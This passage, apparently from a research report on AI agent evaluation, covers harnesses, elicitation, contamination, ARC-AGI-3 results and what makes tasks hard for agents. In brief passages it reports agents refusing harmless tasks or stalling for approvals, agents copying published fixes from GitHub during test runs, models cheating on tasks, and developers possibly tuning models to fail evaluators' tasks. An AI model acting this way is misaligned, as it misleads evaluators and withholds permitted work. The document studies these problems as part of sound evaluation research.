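For someone with a new job, the more important comparison is between a harness built for the task and a general one. Kapoor and colleagues compared a general harness they wrote with specialised ones. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research, the specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, it did better in 11 of 12. A specialised harness contains what its builders learned from earlier attempts at that kind of work, so nobody has had the chance to build one for a job that is new to everyone.

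Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and Liu and Han's results suggest that a current model needs less help of this kind to repair software. But programmers have been improving coding harnesses for years, so even a general one contains a lot of preparation for software repair. The choice of harness may matter more in an unfamiliar environment such as the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### Why safety evaluators want a model's best

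Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into prompts, tools and harness to bring out a model's best performance. METR published guidelines for it in 2024, aimed at measuring what a model could do with moderate further improvement. That improvement could come from someone who steals the model and retrains it, or from one of a popular model's many users finding a better prompt than the evaluators did. Thorough elicitation also makes it harder for a developer to deceive evaluators by adjusting a model to fail their particular tasks while keeping most of the ability behind them.

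Under the guidelines, evaluators treat failures differently depending on how easily someone could fix them. If the agent refuses a harmless task, waits for an approval that nobody will give, or submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left, the failure is spurious. Evaluators can correct the problem and run the task again, or even count the run as a success. If the agent misunderstands a difficult concept or lacks a fact that matters only for that task, the failure counts in the test, though evaluators may try to fix such weaknesses on the development set.

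Some habits that help an agent on one task hurt it on another. An agent that carefully checks every step will avoid mistakes on a short task but may run out of tokens on a long one. The guidelines let evaluators fix these failures during the test too, provided they do so consistently.

This is a sensible way to estimate what a determined user could eventually achieve, and overestimating a dangerous ability is safer than underestimating it. An ordinary user may get worse results on the first day with the agent. METR noticed that GPT-5 in the Codex harness often ended its runs by offering to do more work for a user who wasn't there. An evaluator can discount that, but a company whose agent stops halfway through a job is left with unfinished work. The company can fix this by adding a sentence to the prompt, once it knows the sentence is needed.

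Agent habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others are a bigger problem for new work, because the company may not know whether the job needs a careful agent or a fast one until it has seen the agent fail. An evaluator with a development set has already seen such failures.

It is hard to estimate how much elicitation adds to a typical score. METR's guidelines were informed guesses, published before METR had conducted a full evaluation using them. METR later found that Claude Code and Codex did no better than its own general harnesses, which suggests that further harness engineering adds little on METR's tasks. But those tasks were self-contained and had clear goals. Elicitation may add more on tasks that are not self-contained and lack clear goals.

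### When the agent has seen the answer

A score describes a first attempt even less well when the agent already has the answer. This can happen through contamination, which means that a test's problems or answers are in the model's training data or that the agent can access them during the test.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company looked for contamination by using GPT-5 to question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, over as many as 15 turns. For some tasks, each model could reproduce either the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only the task's identification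 number.

A model that recalls a fix under persistent questioning doesn't necessarily use it in a normal run. OpenAI's best example of memory affecting a result is a django task. Its hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the instructions didn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that django had added edit_only around version 4.1. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training, but it didn't estimate how many points this adds to a score.

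Remembering the original fix helps an agent more when the tests don't match the task. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently, and 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. On many of these, an agent making a first attempt can write a working fix and still fail, while an agent that remembers the original fix can pass. OpenAI recommended replacing the benchmark with SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found less contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

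Agents can also find answers during a run. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, in which the agent located the correct answer in the benchmark's own data or in a paper online. They also found that the harness supplied with τ-bench included some of the benchmark's tasks as worked examples, so they discarded the results they had already paid for.

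Eight cases would hardly change a leaderboard, but copying is much more common when the answers are public code. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and in 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models they fetched the real fix from the code-hosting site GitHub. Liu and Han discarded these runs and disconnected the agents from the internet.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference this can make. One leading model copied published fixes on 351 tasks that it appeared to have solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, so it could do about two-thirds without copying. Some of the other 114 may have failed by chance, since results vary between runs, but chance should turn about as many failures into successes as successes into failures. When another team blocked leaks in the same benchmark, 186 of one model's successes became failures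 and only 15 failures became successes.

Dan and colleagues then repaired the benchmark, cut off access to everything except the model, and removed the fixes from the project histories. Claude Opus 5 completed 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so the best agents don't need to look up answers during a run to do well on this kind of work. But the repairs also made the tasks better prepared. For 119 of them, engineers expanded the instructions to include requirements that the tests already enforced. The original fixes are also still public, so a model may have learned some of them in training.

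### Secret tasks of a familiar kind

Evaluators usually guard against contamination with held-out tasks, which they keep secret from models and their developers until the test. If a task's solution has never been public, the model can't have memorised it and the agent can't find it online. Developers also can't adjust a harness to suit a task they haven't seen. Keeping tasks secret takes some effort, because the model has to read a task to attempt it. When METR tests an open model on its private tasks, it uses only hosting companies that can run the model without keeping the data.

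Even if a task is secret, the model may have practised similar ones many times. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the builders of HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer tasks, published a short description of each task and the time it takes people. METR's suite had few tasks of some lengths, and many of the two-to-four-hour tasks were cybersecurity contests, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. A developer could therefore lengthen a model's time horizon by training it on other contests of this type, without seeing any of METR's tasks.

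The post shows this is possible but gives no evidence that a developer has done it on purpose. A company might train its models on such contests simply because it wants to sell a security product. The higher score would then be a fair guide for a customer who needs that skill, but a poor one for a customer whose four-hour job is unrelated to security.

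## Can AI systems work out an unfamiliar environment without instructions?

Developers can practise for a secret test if its tasks resemble ones they have seen. ARC Prize tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark it launched in March 2026, by making every task different from the others. The benchmark consists of 135 small, handmade video games. The player gets no rules and no description of the goal.

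ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games that are all played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Each game has at least six levels. Random key presses sometimes complete the first level, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. The designers left out letters, numbers and pictures of real things, so a player needs only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs.

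The instructions to the model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest explains only how to reply.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. Official scores come from another 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to AI companies' servers during a test. It keeps the last 55 for a competition and shares them with very few people.

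### Learning one game

A public game called cd82 shows a container, some paint and a pattern in the top-left corner. A new player doesn't know which of these matter. One key turns the container and another applies paint, but the player still has to work out that the container's orientation decides which side gets the paint and that the pattern is the target. Then they have to plan a series of turning and painting steps that reproduces the pattern.

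*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that eleven people tried the game cd82 and eight completed all six levels. Two couldn't get past the second level, but most of those who did finished the game, so learning the rules was apparently harder than applying them.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes g50t, a game in which rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's previous path. The player has to plan each run so that the ghosts hold switches open later. Only 3 of 14 people finished the game.

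### What a score of 100% means

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once. A game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level, and the designers revised or dropped games that were too hard.

In *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize reported, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that people had solved every game, not that a typical person could. In the published data for the 25 public games, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). In *momom2's Shortform*, a critic called the comparison "basically p-hacking" because the method guarantees a high human score. The objection to the 100% is fair, but the gap between people and AI at launch was real. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

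Scores depend on how many actions a player needs, which ARC Prize calls action efficiency. For level *l*, let *a* be the agent's number of actions and *h* the human baseline, which is roughly the median among people who completed that level. The level score *S* and the score *E* for a game with *n* levels, of which the agent completes the first *k*, are

$$S_l = \min\left(\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right), \qquad E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

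An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline on every level scores 25%. ARC Prize ends the run if the agent uses five times the baseline on a level. Later levels count for more, so an agent that completes only the first four levels of a six-level game can score at most 10/21, or 48%.

The "median human" baseline is stricter than it sounds, because weaker players never reach the later levels and so don't affect the median there. However, only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points.

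### Scores below 1%

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of any model in the technical report's launch results. Two models that followed in the spring scored lower, GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize had coding agents compare 160 records of these two models' play with a winning strategy for each game, and people then checked the findings.

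Most often, the models identified what an action did but missed the rule behind it. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key apply paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the target, and scored 0%.

The models also mistook games for superficially similar ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 treated a game called ls20 as the arcade game Breakout and wasted actions testing rules that ls20 didn't have.

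A model could complete a level while misunderstanding the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push objects, and it never recovered from this mistake. Only three of the ten human testers finished ka59, and another three didn't complete any level.

### Memory between moves

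Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% in June, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Later that month Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. It also completed five public games that no model had beaten, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

OpenAI suspected that the harness was lowering its model's score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that after every move, the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, the working text the model produces before it answers. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them. When the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the model gradually lost the record of its moves as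 well.

OpenAI made two changes. It kept the reasoning, and it replaced earlier messages with a summary, a method called compaction, instead of deleting old ones. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. With the Provider Adapter harness, the model keeps its private reasoning and uses the developer's compaction method. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two on the semi-private games at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

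| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Thinking harder before each move didn't make up for forgetting earlier thoughts. Astra did better with memory and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort and only its notes. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the small differences in the right-hand column mean little.

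At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need more exploration than people even after it learned to finish the games. But Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

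Other developers caught up within about two months. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for GPT-6.2, all from November 2026. The list doesn't label the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result.

Many smaller models still score very low on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules a player has to find by acting. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.55% on it, compared with 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of puzzles that show each rule through worked examples. Some of that difference may come from the harness, but solving puzzles from examples is not enough to do well at the games.

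### Is memory a form of preparation?

ARC Prize had a good reason to start with a bare harness, because people can build their own understanding of a game into a more elaborate one. In an example from the technical report, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0.0% on another. The large gain may reflect the harness designers' insight into that kind of game.

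Retained reasoning holds only what the model worked out while playing the current game, so no one prepared it in advance. Human testers also remembered why they had made their last move. MINT Research, a daily research digest, reported that François Chollet made a similar distinction. He ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

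By this standard, 99.9% is the fairer figure to compare with people. The comparison isn't exact, since a model may retain details that a person would forget. But people had an advantage over a model that starts each game afresh, because they played about nine games in a session and could get used to the format.

One entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* scored 63.1% on the public games with an agent that kept what it had learned from one game to the next. The earlier games were somewhat like practice, so the later ones were not first attempts at this kind of task.

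The Standard score is still useful because it measures whether a model writes down what it will need later, when its notes are all it can carry forward. Outsiders can also read all of those notes, whereas the reasoning that Astra retained is hidden even from ARC Prize. But a company that buys an agent will normally get one with memory. OpenAI uses both of its settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

The harness results also cast doubt on the launch scores, because they suggest that much of the early failure came from the test conditions. The launch tests were close to first attempts, because developers had seen only a few sample games. But when Fox and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a full record of its play and tools for running code, it scored 42.4% on the public games, compared with its official 0.50% on the semi-private ones. The higher score doesn't come from a clean first attempt either, since the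 games were public and the Duke team had already worked on some of them.

### Agents that write their own tools

PRO-LONG, the harness that Fox and colleagues built, is a small addition to an ordinary coding agent. It logs every move and the resulting board, and a prompt of about 30 lines explains how to use the log. The agent can search the log and run programs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. Across several leading models, agents with the log scored an average of 18 points higher on the public games than the same kind of agent without it.

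The agents used this setup to build tools for each game. In the seventh level of the game s5i5, Claude Fable 5 wrote a simulator of the game, replayed its recorded moves in it, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, and corrected a mistaken rule.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. When it met guards, it wrote a second program with rules for combat, then a third to predict where the patrols would go. A fourth checked its predictions against the screen. For some games, Astra produced small software libraries. ARC Prize notes that these results measure the model together with its tools, whereas the human testers had no code interpreter or notepad.

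Earlier harnesses left less of this work to the agent. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that gave the agent separate files for a simulator and a planner. The files contained only fixed interfaces, and the agent had to fill in the rest.

Stronger models seem to need less of this guidance. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, gave agents four sets of instructions for the 25 public games. One asked only for a written description of how the game worked. The others required a simulator, and the most demanding also told the agent to simplify it and check it against recorded play. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, agents given the most demanding instructions always scored highest, sometimes narrowly. But GPT-5.5 agents told to build a simulator without simplifying or checking it did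 worse than those asked only for a description.

GPT-5.6 Sol, at maximum effort, completed every public level with only the written description, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. It could still write and run Python programs when they helped. Rodionov warns that the model came out after the public games, so the result doesn't show how well it would do on unseen ones.

Even a much smaller model can do better without ready-made tools. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), the winning team, Tufa Labs, reported that hand-crafted tools hurt its agent's performance and that the agent did better when it wrote its own code. The agent ran on an open model with 27 billion parameters.

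These agents therefore did some of the preparation that benchmark builders normally do, although people still supplied the sandbox, Python and the log. The games also suited this approach unusually well because they are deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so an agent can find any mismatch between its simulator and the log. No one can use this method to check a model of how a client will react to a proposal.

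### How unfamiliar were the games?

ARC-AGI-3 gives the agent less help than the coding benchmarks do. The agent has no manual, no goal beyond winning and, for the semi-private games, no published solution. But it has a working environment and a form of automatic grading, because the game shows which level the agent has reached. Most games also let a player undo a move or restart the level, so a wrong guess wastes only a few actions and rarely ruins the attempt.

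The format was also no longer new when Astra succeeded. ARC Prize had published sample games in July 2025 and the full public set in March 2026, about five months before Astra's result. In Chollet's terms, the semi-private games were new examples of a kind of game developers already knew. A company could therefore have trained a model on similar games, and ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks, deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's standard matching of numbers to colours, although the prompt hadn't explained it.

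ARC Prize's account of Astra includes no comparable sign of training on the format. Such training would not reveal the rules of an unseen game, but it might teach a model to explore well, expect an easy first level and look for a target pattern. That would be a real skill, but it might help less with unfamiliar office software.

Leaks are another possible explanation. In its testing policy, ARC Prize forbids AI companies from keeping the semi-private games but acknowledges that some may leak over time. As one safeguard, it tracks changes in the gap between public and semi-private scores. That gap is hard to interpret because the policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, while the April technical report described them as easier. Still, three companies' models have scored above 97%, and a leak would have to explain all of those results.

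More likely, the best models can work out the rules and goal of a small, closed world they haven't seen before. ARC Prize accepts Astra's result as evidence of this, but notes that the games' fixed mechanics and goals don't reflect how complex and open-ended the real world is. A company could reasonably expect such an agent to learn an undocumented ordering system that has a test mode and responds immediately to each action. The result is much weaker evidence that the agent could work out why customers are leaving, because each experiment may take months and other things change in the meantime.

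## Is missing precedent what makes a task hard for AI agents?

Businesses have always lost customers, and the training data probably contain thousands of analyses of why. So if an agent learns an undocumented ordering system but can't work out why customers are leaving, its failure doesn't show that agents can only do what they have seen before.

### What each explanation predicts

At least four things could make a task hard for an agent, and each should produce a different pattern of results.

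| Explanation | Why the agent fails | Results it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| No precedent | Nothing in the training data or task files shows how to do this kind of work. | Agents do well on familiar work even when they can't test it, and badly on work that needs a new method even when they can. Worked examples help a lot. |
| No cheap check | The agent can't tell whether its work is right, so its mistakes remain. | A test or score helps even if nobody has done the task before. Extra time helps much more with a test than without one. |
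| Vague goal | The agent solves a different problem from the one the person had in mind. | A clearer brief removes most failures. Capable people who are new to the organisation make similar mistakes. |
| Costly or irreversible trials | The agent learns by trying, but can afford few tries. | Agents do much better in a simulator or on a copy than on the real thing, even with the same goal and method. |

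A task can have one of these problems without the others. Designers have made millions of logos, but no program can test whether a client will like a new one. A rocket engine test has a clear goal and an obvious result, but a failure may destroy the engine.

More often the problems occur together, and one can cause another. For instance, models have likely practised most in training on tasks that are easy to check. An agent's success on such a task could come from that practice or from the checks it runs during the attempt.

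Precedent is also a matter of degree. Designing a logo is familiar work, but one client's taste isn't in the training data. Almost any failed task looks new if someone describes it narrowly enough, so missing precedent can be tested as an explanation only if "the same kind of task" has a fixed meaning. Here it means work that many people have done and written about, even if the particular job is new.

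### Months of work with a cheap check

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research estimated how much easy checking helps AI agents with software engineering (SWE). He considered tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no ideas that aren't already on the internet. He estimated that the 50% time horizon on these tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and he thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about four.

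For models available to the public on 1 March, this meant a horizon of between a month and several years of human work. Greenblatt assumed a good harness and a budget for tokens and experiments similar to the cost of a person doing the job. The horizon for 90% success was much shorter. He based the estimate on his own trials, other people's demonstrations and some results that METR and Epoch AI had not yet published. He didn't fit a curve to timed tasks, so his factor of 20 is much less certain than METR's own figures.

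His explanation is that the agent can build its own grader. It writes tests, runs them, fixes whatever fails, and repeats this until the budget runs out. A poor decision does little lasting harm because a later test will probably expose it. The tests may contain mistakes too, but several agents can write them separately, or one agent can keep improving them.

A simple model shows why this could matter so much. Suppose that in each hour's worth of human work, an agent has a small chance *e* of making a mistake that would ruin the result, and that it finds and repairs a share *c* of these mistakes. Its chance of completing a task of *n* hours, and the length at which that chance is one half, are

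$$P = \big(1-e(1-c)\big)^n, \qquad n_{50} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{e(1-c)}$$

Repairing mistakes therefore multiplies the horizon by 1/(1 − *c*). An agent that repairs three mistakes in four gets the factor of four that Greenblatt had expected, and one that repairs 19 in 20 gets his revised factor of 20. At 99 in 100, the factor is 100. Real failures are less evenly spread than in this calculation. Greenblatt notes that success depends mostly on which task the agent gets, and less on whether it slips during a particular run.

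The best-known example is a compiler for the programming language C, which Claude wrote almost entirely by itself in early 2026. A compiler translates a program into instructions a processor can execute. Cotra groups this project with a web browser and the port of a large game, all very well-specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured time horizons suggested.

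C has a published standard, and programmers have been writing compilers for it for half a century. Some of the best are open source. An agent can also test its compiler by compiling a program with both it and an established compiler, then comparing what the two versions do. The project therefore had plenty of precedent and an excellent check, and we can't tell from its success which mattered more.

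MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and Epoch AI, has the same problem. It asks agents to write software that reproduces the behaviour of an existing program, so the original defines the right answer. Agents do better on it than on METR's main suite. METR has suggested that this is because the tasks have a precise specification that agents can check their work against, because AI companies already train on similar tasks, or both.

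In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt makes two observations that help to separate these causes. The first compares three groups of tasks: those where agents can check their own work, those that a developer can grade in training but the agent can't easily check during the attempt, and those that are hard for anyone to check. Greenblatt's impression is that performance drops much more between the first two groups than between the last two. If he is right, being able to check during the attempt matters more than having had graded practice in training.

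The other observation comes from his own projects. He gave agents two software jobs that would take people between 3 and 30 years, along with instructions that took him an hour or two to write. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. The code quality was low, and he had to remind them to keep going and to tidy up.

He also gave them an AI research task that was just as easy to check but required improving something experts had already optimised. The agents made as much progress as a strong professional would in between a few days and a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

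The results of all three jobs were easy to check, so difficulty in checking can't explain this difference. If agents depend on precedent, we would expect this difference once the known ideas run out. But the evidence comes from one research task, which Greenblatt doesn't describe in detail, and the agents also lost time waiting for experiments to finish.

### Looking for the pattern in METR's tasks

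If checks or precedent matter this much, METR tasks that have them should be easier for agents than their length suggests. In June 2026 a researcher with access to METR's task data looked for this pattern. The researcher had GPT-5.4 enter the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task, with the same tools as an agent attempting it, and grade the task on about 25 factors. Most were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent could check its exact score with little effort, or might have to abandon a half-working solution and start again.

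The researcher measured difficulty as the difference between how often a model succeeded and how often its time horizon predicted it would. For model *m* and task *j*,

$$r_{m,j} = s_{m,j} - \hat{p}_{m,j}$$

where *s* is the model's average success rate on the task and *p̂* is the rate predicted by its fitted curve. If a curve gives a model a 40% chance on a task and the model succeeds in 70% of its runs, *r* is +0.3, and the task is easier than its length suggests. The researcher averaged *r* over four models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and two from Anthropic (Opus 4.5 and 4.6).

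The factor closest to precedent was "only known approaches". A task had this factor if an agent could succeed by combining methods it knew from training or from the material provided, and trying them step by step. The agent had to know roughly how to carry out each method, not just that it existed.

The analysis found almost no clear effects. Before running it on the full set, the researcher had named three factors as the most promising, including a version of Greenblatt's category that wasn't limited to software. Their effects were small and uncertain, and one was the opposite of what was expected. In a wider set of factors, the only one with a statistically significant effect in the expected direction was "only known approaches", and that effect was barely significant, on just one of three measures.

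The researcher still believes that agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than others. METR's suite is a poor place to look for the reason, because it contains only software tasks that a program can grade, and these may vary too little. Comparing them is like studying how height affects basketball by comparing professional players, most of whom are already tall.

The measurements were also rough. GPT-5.4 had to answer yes or no about vague properties, and the researcher checked only some of its answers. When a model cheated, the run counted as a failure even if the model could have done the task honestly. Errors in the human completion times would make some tasks look easier or harder for agents than they are.

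These are fair reasons not to treat the result as a refutation, but the result should still reduce confidence in any simple rule. Greenblatt's factor of 20 compares METR's suite with tasks outside it, so it could be correct even if the same task properties explain little within the suite. The researcher guessed that what matters most is how close a task is to the model's training and whether the agent can improve its answer in small steps. That guess combines precedent with checking, and the data couldn't separate the two.

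### The same tasks with written guidance

Experimenters can also add precedent to a task and leave everything else unchanged. SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench, the latter focused on real software projects, test the effect of "skills", short documents that explain how to do a kind of work, what to check and which mistakes to avoid. Both mainly report whether agents complete more tasks with a skill, so the reason a skill helps remains unclear.

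To look for the reason, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, ran agents on tasks from SkillsBench and two versions of Terminal-Bench and collected records of successful and failed runs. They then turned sets of five records into skills and had agents attempt the tasks with a skill available.

| Model and benchmark | No guidance | Skill from five successful runs | Skill from five failed runs |
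|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8% | 72.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SkillsBench | 47.6% | 74.3% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4% | 75.5% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 53.9% | 74.5% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 56.2% | 66.9% | 46.2% |

Skills, which here are guidance based on successful runs, raised the success rate by 11 to 29 percentage points. This is the best evidence for the precedent explanation, because the environment, goal and grader stayed the same. But the guidance came from earlier runs on the benchmarks' own tasks, so it was probably much closer to the task than anything a company would have for a new job, and an agent that uses it is no longer making a first attempt.

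The skills rarely supplied missing knowledge. Jiang and colleagues compared records of runs with and without guidance and classified what the guidance had changed. In 65.7% of the cases with skills, the skill mainly kept the agent to a reliable procedure, such as setting up the software in the right order and checking the output before submitting it. In just 4.5%, the skill provided a fact the agent lacked. Some of the apparent benefit of precedent therefore came from better checking.

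Examples also didn't always help. On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 75.5% of runs when given a skill based on five successful runs, but in only 44.5% when given cleaned-up records of those same five runs, which was worse than with no guidance. The records included dead ends and irrelevant detail, which can mislead an agent or use up its time.

The guidance also didn't have to match the task exactly. When Jiang and colleagues enlarged the library of skills from 5 to 100, the intended skills fell from 29.6% to 3.3% of the skills agents used. The success rate stayed about the same, partly because skills for related tasks could also help.

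Work that nobody has done has no successful runs to learn from. The nearest comparison is the skills based only on failures, which made agents worse in all six cases. A company whose agent has failed five times at a new job may therefore do better to start over than to have the agent turn its failures into advice.

### Familiar work that agents get wrong

If missing precedent is what makes a task hard, agents should also do well on familiar work, even when they have no test to check it against. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, checks this with projects that freelancers were paid to complete, in fields such as design, architecture and video. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work.

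The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) treats the ability to complete entire remote projects as a sign of a coming shock to office work. The success rate rose sixfold in nine months, and stronger models have come out since. But in July the best agent still failed at about five projects in six, even though the projects came from trades that people practise every day and document extensively.

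Missing precedent can't easily explain that. The lack of an easy check is a better explanation, because an agent can't run a test to find out whether an animation looks right. Another possible explanation is that many of the projects require an agent to judge images or sound, or to use specialised design software, while Greenblatt's long tasks needed only a command line. Agents may have failed some projects because they couldn't detect their mistakes, and others because they couldn't use the software.

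Epoch AI's tests on its own work involve fewer specialised tools. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks the organisation does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the background information themselves, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. In an earlier trial, an Epoch researcher tried to hand over some of his own tasks to AI, which failed all of them.

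An agent can score 65% without completing 65% of the jobs, because a research plan can meet most of the criteria and still be unusable if it addresses the wrong question. The work is familiar to Epoch's staff, who do it routinely, but an agent may not know what they learned from earlier projects. Some of the failures could therefore come from a vague goal as well as from a missing check.

### Longer tasks and questions of judgment

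In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks to METR's suite that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some more open-ended tasks that require judgment. Progress hadn't slowed on the tasks with checkable answers. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would make the time horizon grow roughly tenfold in a year.

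Agents did worse on the more expensive tasks, as the costly-trials explanation predicts, but the difference was modest, and expensive tasks may also be more complicated.

Results on the judgment tasks were different. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The same article describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". In Faisal's summary, no model cleared the bar. These statements don't fully agree, but all of them put the best models near or below METR's minimum standard. They also suggest that models have improved.

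In the other judgment task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophers have criticised each other's arguments in print for more than two thousand years, so a lack of written precedent is an unlikely cause. The expense of repeated trials is also unlikely to be the cause, since rereading an argument costs almost nothing. More likely, models do worse because they can't check their scores and because the standard for a good argument is hard to state. They have probably also had less graded practice at this than at programming.

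Greenblatt noticed a similar weakness when he tried to automate AI safety research. His agents completed straightforward tasks that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. Their biggest problem was poor judgment. They made somewhat bad choices or considered a result good when it wasn't. He partly made up for this by having them work much more thoroughly than a person would.

Trends across fields also fit the idea that checking matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can verify answers. It found no similar speed-up on WeirdML V2, where models had no external tools, but those data cover too short a period to rule one out. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

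However, agents can still struggle in fields where their work can be checked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that estimated success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. The estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

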